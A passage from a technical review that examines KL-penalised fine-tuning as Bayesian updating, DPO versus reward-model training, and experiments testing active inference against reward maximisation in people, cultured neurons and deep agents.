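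In a further test on four simulated control tasks, only the agent trained with the entropy bonus did well on the altered reward $r - \log\pi$. This result is less informative than it looks, because the expectation of the altered reward is the expected original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is the objective this agent was trained on.

### Cautious averaging and pessimistic beliefs

Rosas and colleagues derive the KL penalty from a general identity, which they also apply to attitudes to risk. For any distribution $\mu$, function $f$ and number $\beta > 0$,

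$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[e^{\beta f}\big] = \max_{\nu}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\nu}[f] - \frac{1}{\beta}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu \,\|\, \mu)\Big\}.$$

If $\mu$ is a reference policy, the maximising $\nu$ is the policy of an agent with a KL penalty. If $\mu$ is the distribution of next states, the identity describes an agent that likes risk. With a negative $\beta$, the maximum becomes a minimum and the agent avoids risk.

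With $\beta = -1$, the earlier option that pays 3 with a probability of 25% and otherwise nothing has a value of 0.27, well below its mean of 0.75. The value is the same if an adversary cuts the chance of payment from 25% to 1.6% and a penalty of 0.22 nats for changing the odds is added to the new mean. This pessimism is the reverse of the optimism that exact conditioning produces. As $\beta$ falls towards minus infinity, the penalty for changing the odds disappears and the option is worth only its worst outcome, as in robust control. Rosas and colleagues call the exchange between the return and the method of averaging "assessment duality".

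Their "representation duality" expresses caution by changing the probabilities. Some investors judge an option by the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. The worst 90% of the same option's outcomes average 0.5, and setting the chance of payment to one in six gives an ordinary expected reward of 0.5 too. Although such measures generally don't satisfy the Bellman equation, changing the probabilities can make it hold. But the change depends on which outcomes are worst, so it requires knowing the returns first.

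An observer of one agent's choices cannot tell whether the agent has curved utilities, a cautious way of averaging or pessimistic beliefs, so in that respect the dualities only rename terms. They become useful when a property that is hard to see in the other descriptions is clear in one of them, such as a guaranteed minimum or a step-by-step recursion.

### Fine-tuning as Bayesian updating

A KL penalty has a more specific meaning when the reference policy exists before the reward does. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then often fine-tune it by reinforcement learning, using a reward model that predicts human judgements. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out that without the penalty, the objective favours producing only the highest-scoring answer, even if the reward is perfect and the model has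 explored every answer. They call this distribution collapse.

The usual remedy is to subtract $\alpha$ times the KL divergence of the new model from the pretrained model $\pi_0$. The optimal probability of an answer $y$ is then

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\alpha},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the pretrained model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood (the optimality variable again). The optimism about chance that spoils exact conditioning elsewhere does not arise here, provided each answer has a definite reward, because adding a word to a text has only one possible result.

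Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, each with a reward of 1, and one wrong answer, C, with a reward of 0. The pretrained model usually answers C.

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Optimum at $\alpha = 1$ | 48% | 16% | 36% |
| Optimum at $\alpha = 0.5$ | 62% | 21% | 17% |
| Optimum at $\alpha = 0.1$ | 75% | 25% | 0.007% |

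Reward alone doesn't determine how probability is divided between A and B, but the formula does, because answers with equal rewards keep their original odds, here three to one, at every value of $\alpha$. For answers with different rewards, the log odds change by the difference in reward divided by $\alpha$. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also proves that the optimum gives nonzero probability to exactly the answers the reference model could produce.

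In practice, developers have the pretrained model, the reward and $\alpha$ before fine-tuning begins, so the formula has no free parameters. If a theorist could choose the reward after fine-tuning, some reward would again fit almost any model.

### Do trained models reach the predicted distribution?

The formula describes the optimum, and training may stop short of it. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) gives an exact identity for the shortfall. With $J$ for the penalised objective and the weight written as $\alpha$,

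$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

In the example, a model that always gives answer A has collapsed completely. If a correct answer is worth 1, this model scores 0.24 below the optimum at $\alpha = 0.5$, but only 0.03 below it at $\alpha = 0.1$. Nearly all of that 0.03 comes from how the model divides its probability between the two correct answers. With a weak penalty, a model can therefore score very close to the optimum and still lose all its variety, and small training errors could cause this.

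Recent evidence on real models mostly concerns diversity and bears only indirectly on the formula. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy. The penalty helped generalisation if the base model was already capable, and could hold back a weak one. These results agree with the direction of the formula's predictions. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse comes from maximising expected return and persists even under careful tuning, so it proposes changing how rewards are assigned to answers. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead traces the loss of diversity to a target distribution that deteriorates over long training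 as variance accumulates. If that is right, the fixed target $\pi^*$ poorly describes what a long training run approaches.

A direct test would compare the odds of equally rewarded answers before and after training. It would not require an estimate of $\alpha$, and some models would probably fail it.

The formula is also a less reliable guide to models trained without an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that developers can get much the same effect by stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. It doubts that the result of Korbak and colleagues holds exactly for early stopping, though it considers such limiting results only suggestive of practice anyway. In an experiment by Leo Gao and colleagues, models trained with a penalty scored higher on the reward model at a given distance than models trained without one, but no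 higher on the true reward.

Korbak and colleagues note that their account does not explain why, during fine-tuning, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The formula may partly explain this. If rewards under the pretrained model have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum for a given $\alpha$ has an expected reward higher by $\sigma^2/\alpha$ and a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\alpha^2$. The gain is then $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, which matches the observed pattern. But this compares optima at different values of $\alpha$, while the pattern concerns a single training run, so the explanation works only if the run passes close to those optima.

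Korbak and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning, because maximising reward without a divergence penalty makes models degenerate, whereas some methods that minimise a different divergence work well and are not equivalent to reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to credit the divergence with preserving variety, but a weaker reason to drop the name "reinforcement learning", since the penalised objective is the same under either description. More practically, they point out that the Bayesian view separates choosing a target distribution from reaching it. A model may be bad because its target is bad or because it approximates a good target poorly, and these problems need different fixes.

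The separation also lets a developer approximate the posterior without retraining the model, for instance by discarding unacceptable answers and sampling again. *Q♯* (2025) uses the closed form more directly. It learns to predict the average exponentiated future reward over texts the reference model would write, and uses that prediction to adjust the probability of each next word. Because the reference model never changes, this is ordinary supervised learning with a fixed target, which *Q♯* describes as much more stable in practice.

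### Training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \alpha\log Z.$$

No computer can calculate $Z$, which is a sum over every possible answer, but preference data make it unnecessary. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z$ cancels. One can therefore train the policy directly, by minimising

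$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \alpha\log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}\right)$$

over pairs in which the judge preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. In the example, a Bradley–Terry judge prefers A to C 73% of the time and is indifferent between A and B. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the only policy that fits both facts gives the answers 62%, 21% and 17%, as in the table. The developer gets there without a reward model or any reinforcement learning.

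The identity is exact, but its use depends on people's choices following the Bradley–Terry model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, consider this assumption unreasonable for judgements pooled from many raters, which may form a cycle that no reward can reproduce. The network must also be able to represent the optimal policy, and training must find it.

Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then optimising a policy against it, provided that the optimisation is exact, the policy class contains the relevant optimal policies, and the reward model can express exactly the same reward functions as the policy does through its log probabilities. The result holds for any amount of data, however narrow. They also prove a related theorem about SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human examples to its own output.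 A linear version of SPIN has the same expected gradient as imitating the examples, because the model's own samples only estimate a quantity that always equals 1.

### Why equivalent objectives perform differently

Developers have repeatedly found that training a reward model first produces better models than training the policy directly on preferences, although these theorems imply that the extra step should gain nothing. A reward model trained on a set of preferences contains no information beyond those preferences, and the answers that the policy generates for itself add none.

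Swamy and colleagues tried to reproduce this gap while keeping everything else the same. They trained Pythia language models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. The offline method applied DPO to the human preferences. The online method trained a reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same checkpoint, then sampled 25 summaries for each post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied DPO to the best and the worst. Both methods used the same optimiser and settings, and GPT-4o judged the results. The online method won clearly, and its win rate stayed about 10 to 12 percentage points higher when the training data varied in size.

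They then tested several explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online method exploits the judge's tastes | Calculate the shared training objective without the judge | An online round still improved the offline policy |
| Redundant samples make optimisation easier | Nearly triple the prompts for the online method | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models benefit more from varied data | Draw all training pairs from a single model | An online round still improved the offline policy |

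Another suggested explanation is that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference. This could happen in the three-answer example if the data compare only A with C. The loss then fixes the ratio between their probabilities but doesn't constrain B's, so a policy that gives the answers 8%, 90% and 2% fits as well as the true optimum. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. But both of their methods used the same regulariser, and in earlier work, adding an explicit KL penalty did not make DPO perform as well as online methods.

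The explanation they favour is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. The reward model then only has to learn a fairly simple function, and the second stage looks for a policy optimal for it. DPO has to search among all policies, including those optimal only for very complicated rewards. In a maze, for example, a few successful routes are enough to teach a reward model that reaching the exit without crossing a wall is good, whereas a policy has to learn which way to turn in every square.

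This also explains how two objects can correspond exactly but differ in difficulty. Going from a policy to its reward takes only a logarithm, but going from a reward to its best policy means solving a planning problem. The reward that DPO learns word by word is a Q-value, which already contains the solution to that problem. In the experiments, reward models that scored a whole summary at once predicted unseen preferences better than those built from word probabilities, and adding DPO's reference policy made the predictions even worse. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

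The explanation predicts that the gap closes when judging is no easier than writing, and Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, and the online method's advantage shrank to about 1 point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for overlap with a reference summary. A reward model can match this score only if it encodes the reference text, which makes the best summary trivial to write. The online method gained nothing here, although the offline policy still had room to improve, since another round of offline training raised its score slightly.

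The two tests support the explanation because either could have failed, but they also changed more than the difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries leave less room for any method to outperform the others, and all the experiments concern summarisation with fairly small models. The explanation also implies that the gap should vanish once there are enough preferences to determine the policy everywhere. The gap showed no sign of shrinking at any amount of data tested, which is consistent with the explanation only if the full set of about 93,000 comparisons is still far too small.

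## Experiments that compare the frameworks' predictions

Swamy and colleagues could test explanations of a performance gap because their two training methods shared the same data, optimiser and regulariser. Experiments comparing active inference with reward maximisation have rarely been so well controlled. The models usually differ in several ways at once, so one may fit better because of a learning rule or adjustable parameter that the other could also have included.

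In a 2024 review, *The empirical status of predictive coding and active inference*, Hodson, Mehta and Smith found that most studies of active inference in people fitted the model to behaviour to describe differences between individuals or groups. The models fitted reasonably well, but few studies formally compared them with rivals such as ordinary reinforcement learning. Another review, *Prediction in action*, aims to answer the complaint that active inference makes few distinctive, falsifiable predictions.

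### Lotteries over snacks

One distinctive prediction is that an agent that minimises a KL divergence should prefer varied (high-entropy) outcomes, even when it has nothing to learn from them. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior*, asked 20 hungry students to make 300 choices between two lotteries. Each lottery contained one to four different snacks, all equally likely and all from the middle of the student's ranking. At the end, each student received a snack from one of the lotteries they had chosen. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar expected utilities but different numbers of snacks.

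For a lottery of $n$ snacks with utilities $u_i$, the active inference model uses the score

$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_i + \ln n.$$

The second term, $\ln n$, is the entropy of the outcome. The rival model, expected utility, omits it. Both models multiply the score by a precision $\gamma$ and exponentiate it to get choice probabilities. If two lotteries have the same average utility, expected utility predicts that each is equally likely to be chosen, while active inference predicts odds of $(n_1/n_2)^\gamma$ in favour of the one with more possible outcomes. If one lottery has four possible snacks and the other has one, these odds are 16 to 1 when $\gamma = 2$.

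In a regression that also controlled for risk (the variance of the utilities), entropy had a positive coefficient for 16 of the 20 students, 14 of them statistically significant. Three others significantly avoided entropy. On the trials where the two fitted models disagreed most, 75% of choices matched active inference's predictions. But the researchers had selected those trials using models fitted to the same choices, so this figure does not measure how well the theory predicts new choices.

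Adding entropy to the regression improved the fit for 16 students, including the three who avoided entropy, after a penalty for the extra parameter. Those three students' choices support including an entropy coefficient in the regression, but they count against a theory that requires the coefficient to be positive.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues also fitted the two models directly and compared them by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalises free parameters. In their convention, a score closer to zero is better.

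| Model | Free parameters per student | Total BIC score |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference, separate precision for each student | 6 | −4,680 |
| Expected utility, separate precision for each student | 6 | −4,957 |
| Active inference, precision fixed at 4 | 5 | −5,171 |
| Expected utility, precision fixed at 4 | 5 | −5,167 |

Five of the parameters are preferences for snacks. When each student had a separate precision, active inference fitted 15 of the 20 students better, although one student accounts for about two thirds of the difference in the totals. The researchers' group-level test, which is less sensitive to such outliers, strongly favoured this version of active inference. The advantage disappears when the precision is fixed.

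The reason is that precision has an additional role in the active inference model. The preferences can take any scale, so $\gamma$ in effect sets how much a student cares about variety. In the expected utility model, doubling every utility and halving $\gamma$ leaves the predictions unchanged. Fixing $\gamma$ should therefore not have lowered that model's total score, yet it fell by 210 points. This suggests that the limits on the parameters, or the fitting procedure, affected the comparison. The results favour a model in which people differ in how much they value variety, and give little support to any single weight on entropy.

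A second experiment replaced the snacks with coloured squares, which the participants could not eat or keep. The 19 participants still tended to choose options with more colours, so the taste for variety probably does not depend on food. But someone who likes to see more items on a screen would choose the same way in both experiments. Because every item was equally likely, entropy was the logarithm of the number of items. Unequal odds would separate a preference for entropy from a preference for more items. If one of four snacks has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy falls from 1.39 nats to 0.17, while the number of items stays the same.

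### The two-step task

Information gain is harder to isolate than entropy, because people who only want reward also gather information to use later. *Active inference and the two-step task* (Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg, 2022) re-analysed the choices of 278 people from four published datasets. In this task, a participant first picks one of two options. Each option leads to its own pair of further options 70% of the time and to the other option's pair 30% of the time. The participant then picks from that pair and either wins or does not. In one dataset, the outcome was instead an electric shock or no shock. The chances of winning drift, so an option that was poor earlier may have improved.

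Psychologists designed the task to separate two ways of learning. A model-free learner repeats choices that were followed by a win. A model-based learner also takes into account the transition that led to the win, so if that transition was rare, it tends to switch its first choice. The standard reinforcement learning model of the task combines the two and has no information bonus.

The active inference model chooses by expected free energy. A parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of its preferences, and the log preference for a win exceeds that for a loss by $2\lambda$ nats. A yes-or-no outcome can provide at most 0.69 nats of information. At $\lambda = 1$, that much information would make up for a chance of winning that is 35 percentage points lower. At $\lambda = 10$, the largest value allowed, it would make up for only 3.5 points, so the agent hardly differs from a reward maximiser.

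Gijsen and colleagues compared the models by BIC and by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which usually penalises parameters less. The numbers in brackets estimate the share of people that the favoured theory describes better:

| Dataset | Participants | Favoured by AIC | Favoured by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | Active inference (0.86) | Active inference (0.82) |
| Spaceship | 21 | Active inference (0.89) | Active inference (0.87) |
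| Online | 197 | Hybrid model (0.57) | Active inference (0.68) |
| Shock, two conditions | 36 | Hybrid model (0.50 and 0.59) | Active inference (0.66 and 0.65) |

Active inference did clearly better only in the two smallest datasets, whose participants had received the fullest explanation of the task. In the other two rows, BIC was more favourable to active inference than AIC was, which is odd. A count from the published equations gives seven free parameters for the hybrid model and eight or nine for the versions of active inference, so BIC should have been less favourable. Gijsen and colleagues also write that the additional parameters of active inference did not improve the fit enough, which would explain the opposite BIC result. Unless they fixed some of the parameters, these two rows are hard to interpret.

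Even the clear results may have little to do with expected free energy. The hybrid model stores one estimate for each option, whereas the active inference model stores a probability distribution and gradually forgets what it has learned about options it has not tried. Versions of the active inference model without this forgetting fitted poorly. In the Magic Carpet and Spaceship data, the advantage of active inference correlated with how much people used model-based reasoning (0.71 and 0.63) and was only weakly related to $\lambda$. Gijsen and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in learning rules prevents a direct comparison of how the models choose actions.

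The models also plan differently. The model-based part of the hybrid model values a pair of options by the better one, since a sensible person would pick it. The active inference model adds up the expected free energies of both. If information gain is ignored, it ranks a pair with winning chances of 55% and 55% above a pair with 75% and 25%, although a participant could win more often with the second pair. This ranking is specific to one implementation, and sophisticated inference would not produce it.

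About half of the participants had a $\lambda$ low enough for information to matter. Some people in the Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments reported that they deliberately visited one pair several times and then the other. When Gijsen and colleagues simulated the fitted active inference model, it reproduced this pattern only weakly, even with the parameters of the people who seemed most interested in information. The hybrid model did not reproduce the pattern at all, but it did reproduce the model-free tendency to repeat a winning choice, which the active inference model did not. A reinforcement learner with the same probability distributions and forgetting, but no information bonus, would have been a fairer comparison than the hybrid model.

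A more recent study, *Surprise-minimization as a solution to the structural credit assignment problem*, has better-matched rival models but tests a different claim. Its participants made two decisions at once and had to work out which outcome belonged to which decision. The surprise-minimising model has four parameters: a learning rate, an inverse temperature, a tendency to repeat choices, and a rate for learning the assignment of outcomes to decisions. The four rivals have only the first three. Three of them assume a fixed assignment (correct, wrong or an even mixture), and the fourth treats the two decisions as a single choice among four combinations. The study reports that the surprise-minimising model captured people's behaviour. None of the rivals can learn the assignment, so this is evidence that people learn it, but a reward-maximising learner that updated its beliefs about the assignment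 by Bayes' rule might fit equally well.

### Predicting changes in cultured neurons

In experiments on neurons, researchers can try to predict learning itself. As a first step, Takuya Isomura, Hideaki Shimazaki and Friston proved an equivalence in 2022 for a class of simple neural networks in which neural activity and connection strengths both change to reduce a single cost function. This cost has the same form as variational free energy for a certain POMDP. Activity corresponds to beliefs about hidden states, connection strengths to beliefs about how those states cause observations, and firing thresholds to priors.

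For a neuron with activity $x$ between 0 and 1 and inputs $o_i$, the correspondence is easy to see in the equation

$$\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = \sum_i w_i o_i + h.$$

If $x$ is the probability that some hidden source is active, the left-hand side is its log odds. Each input then changes the log odds by a fixed amount, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence, and the constant $h$ includes the prior log odds. Suppose a single electrode pulses with probability 3/4 when the source is active and 1/4 when it is not. With even prior odds, the activity should be 0.75 after a pulse and 0.25 without one. If the neuron becomes more excitable and $h$ rises by $\ln 3$, these values become 0.90 and 0.50. The neuron now behaves as though the prior probability of an active source were 75%.

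Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston use the complete class theorem to argue that such a network is Bayesian under some prior. That general claim excludes very little. The specific correspondence is more useful because researchers can use it to identify a network's prior and beliefs, then predict what the network will do next.

In 2023 Isomura, Kiyoshi Kotani, Yasuhiko Jimbo and Friston tried this on rat cortical neurons grown on electrode arrays. Two hidden sources, each switching on and off at random, determined the pulses on 32 electrodes. Half the electrodes followed the first source with probability 3/4 and the second source otherwise, and the other half did the reverse. Over many sessions, some neurons began responding mainly to one source and some to the other, although no electrode carried either source alone.

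The researchers first estimated the thresholds and the effective connection strengths from responses in the early sessions. They used these estimates to calculate how the connections should change to reduce free energy as more stimuli arrived. The predictions matched the later changes well, even though the researchers did not refit the model to the later responses. The researchers also used drugs to make some cultures more excitable and others less so. Both treatments disrupted the separation of the sources, as a distorted prior would.

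The forecast of learning could have failed, because a network with fixed connections would have shown no growing preference for either source, and a different learning rule, given the same early data, could have predicted a different course. But because of the equivalence, a neuroscientist who describes the same network in terms of thresholds and Hebbian learning, in which connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, has the same equations and makes the same predictions with the same number of fitted quantities. The experiment therefore supports this class of network but cannot show that the neurons infer causes rather than just follow its learning rule.

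The drug results separate the theories even less, because almost any model of a neuron implies that a more excitable neuron responds less selectively. The cultures also do not choose actions, so the experiment does not test whether brains plan by expected free energy or by reward. A sharper test would compare the free energy forecast with forecasts from several learning rules outside the class, each fitted to the same early sessions.

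### Deep networks and a sign that discouraged exploration

Artificial agents remove some of this ambiguity, because a researcher can change the objective and keep the rest of the agent the same. Millidge was among the first to build active inference agents from deep neural networks. Early active inference agents could solve only small grid worlds, and he found that this was because they used tables to represent the world. When he replaced the tables with networks, the agents performed about as well as deep reinforcement learning agents.

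Looking back in 2024, Millidge concluded that scaling depends on the model an agent uses and hardly at all on whether its objective is called reward or free energy. He had hoped active inference would at least explore better, but after working through the derivations, he came to think that adding an exploration bonus to a reinforcement learner could give the same benefit. He still sees promise in structured models of small discrete worlds, where more careful Bayesian methods may be practical. Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026), who are enthusiastic about active inference, similarly write in *Distributional Active Inference* that earlier work had mostly rediscovered known exploration bonuses and brought no major practical gains.

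In one experiment, the supposed exploration bonus stopped the agent from exploring. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues built an agent in stages to check each part. They started with a network that compresses images into hidden states, then added one that predicts the next state, and finally a critic that scores actions. They trained one version of the critic to maximise reward and another to minimise expected free energy, and tried three ways of turning scores into actions. In the task, dSprites, the agent moves shapes around in an image.

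The reward maximiser solved the task. The version with "epistemic value" in its objective almost always chose the action "down", which had an average reward of zero, while the other actions had negative averages. By repeating one action, the agent became very good at predicting its effects. As a result, there was little divergence between its forecast of the next state and its belief after seeing the next image, and the epistemic value term favoured a small divergence.

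The information gain in expected free energy should instead make the agent look for large divergences. In an earlier formula by Millidge, which Champion and colleagues also discuss, the divergence has a plus sign, so the formula penalises information gain. The result is good evidence against this objective, but weak evidence against one that gives information gain the correct sign. Champion and colleagues also point out that an earlier deep agent, by Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues, did solve dSprites, although its derivation rests on two independence assumptions that its designers did not prove. Champion and colleagues regard the right form of epistemic value for deep networks as an open question.

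### Distributional active inference

Akgül and colleagues report better results, from an algorithm that contains no explicit information bonus. It is a form of distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole distribution of an agent's future reward instead of only the average. They tested it on 19 simulated control tasks with soft robots, running animals and raw camera images. One of the rivals, DTD3, was their own ablation, meant to be the same agent with only the active inference component removed. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is best, among four algorithms in the first two rows and five in the last:

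| Tasks | Speed of learning, full agent | Speed of learning, DTD3 | Final reward, full agent | Final reward, DTD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robots (7) | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Simulated bodies (7) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Camera images (5) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The full agent's gains over DTD3 varied by task. On one of the hardest tasks, making a simulated dog run, the full agent finished with an average reward of 382 and DTD3 with 260. On two of the soft-robot tasks, DTD3 finished slightly ahead. The full agent needed about 12% more computing time than DTD3.

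The ablation, DTD3, removes a model of noise. With this model, the full agent learns how unreliable each of its predictions is, so an error counts for less where returns are hard to predict. In a simpler version for small problems, the two published algorithms are the same line by line except for the loss function that contains the noise model. An engineer could add the same loss to a reinforcement learner without mentioning active inference. The algorithm chooses actions by their predicted average return, so if the noise model also encourages exploration, as Akgül and colleagues argue, it does so indirectly.

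The derivation leaves no information bonus because Akgül and colleagues represent the agent's goals by an intervention that replaces the distribution of observations with the preferred one. After this replacement, observations no longer depend on hidden states, so they carry no information about them and the information gain disappears. The resulting objective combines a term for fitting a model of the world with the expected log preference and the entropy of the policy. Akgül and colleagues describe the last two as maximum entropy reinforcement learning. In their continuous control experiments, they left out the entropy term because random noise in the actions worked better.

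They also designed a problem to show when the method should help. An agent moves on a two-dimensional grid whose transitions and rewards depend on one hidden dimension. As the grid grew, a model-based learner and an ordinary distributional learner stopped finding the reward, while their algorithm continued to reach it. On a similar problem with no hidden structure, the algorithms performed alike over long distances. This matches their prediction that the method helps most when many states can be grouped together. But the ordinary distributional learner had a network of the same size and could have grouped states too, so here too the difference in results came from the loss function.

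### Planning with an information bonus in a learned world

*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) tests the information terms most directly. The agent begins with no data and an untrained neural network, and learns how its world responds to its actions. Its four tasks are swinging up a pendulum, driving the mountain car, raising the tip of a two-link arm (the acrobot) and balancing a pole on a cart. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so it gives no guidance until the agent has been there.

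The table shows the percentage of steps that each method spent at the goal in its tenth episode, averaged over ten runs. PETS is an established method that also plans with a learned model. The researchers chose the weight of its bonus separately for each task, taking the best of four.

| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Acrobot | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 75 | 38 | 21 | 89 |
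| Same agent without information terms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| PETS | 0 | 0 | 3 | 42 |
| PETS with an exploration bonus | 27 | 33 | 13 | 42 |
| Random actions | 3 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

Nuijten and de Vries planned to count successful runs, but changed the measure after seeing that random actions met the success criterion in most acrobot episodes. Both measures lead to the same conclusion about the information terms. The new measure is of little use for the mountain car, because a car that passes the top of the hill can get stuck inside the goal region. This is why random actions score 32%.

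The comparison between the first two rows is well controlled, since both agents have the same model and planner. Without the information terms, the agent did worse than random actions on three tasks. It plans 40 steps ahead, so when the goal is further away than that, every plan looks equally good and the agent stays near its starting point. The exception is the cart-pole, where random movements often swing the pole upright, so the agent finds the goal by chance.

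This is strong evidence that an information bonus helps a planner that holds its beliefs about the world fixed while it plans, as the comparison planner and the naive planners discussed earlier do. However, a Bayes-optimal reward maximiser would not need the bonus, though finding its policy here would take far too much computation.

The exploration bonus is also not unique to active inference, since dividing the log preferences by $\tau$ leads to the same choices as giving a reward maximiser an exploration bonus of weight $\tau$. Nuijten and de Vries state this equivalence and test it. On three of the tasks, with six runs per setting, every run succeeded for values of $\tau$ from 0.1 to 1. At $\tau = 10$, only four of six runs succeeded on the pendulum and two of six on the cart-pole, because the agent kept exploring instead of staying at the goal. One scale for the log preferences suited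 all four tasks, while PETS needed different weights for different tasks. Nuijten and de Vries expect the best scale to change on larger problems.

The usual expected free energy includes a bonus for the information that observations are expected to provide. This agent adds a second bonus for learning how hidden states change, which comes from the epistemic prior over actions. The experiment removes both bonuses at once, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

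The comparison with PETS is less informative about the objective. PETS represents uncertainty with five separate networks, searches for plans by random sampling, looks 25 steps ahead and updates its model after each episode. The active inference agent has a single network with an uncertain last layer, improves its plans by gradient descent and updates its model every 100 steps. Any of these differences could explain why it outperformed PETS even on the cart-pole, where its information terms had no effect. The information terms were also unnecessary when rewards were denser, increasing steadily towards the goal. Across the pendulum and the cart-pole, the agent succeeded in all 20 runs without these terms and in 19 with them.
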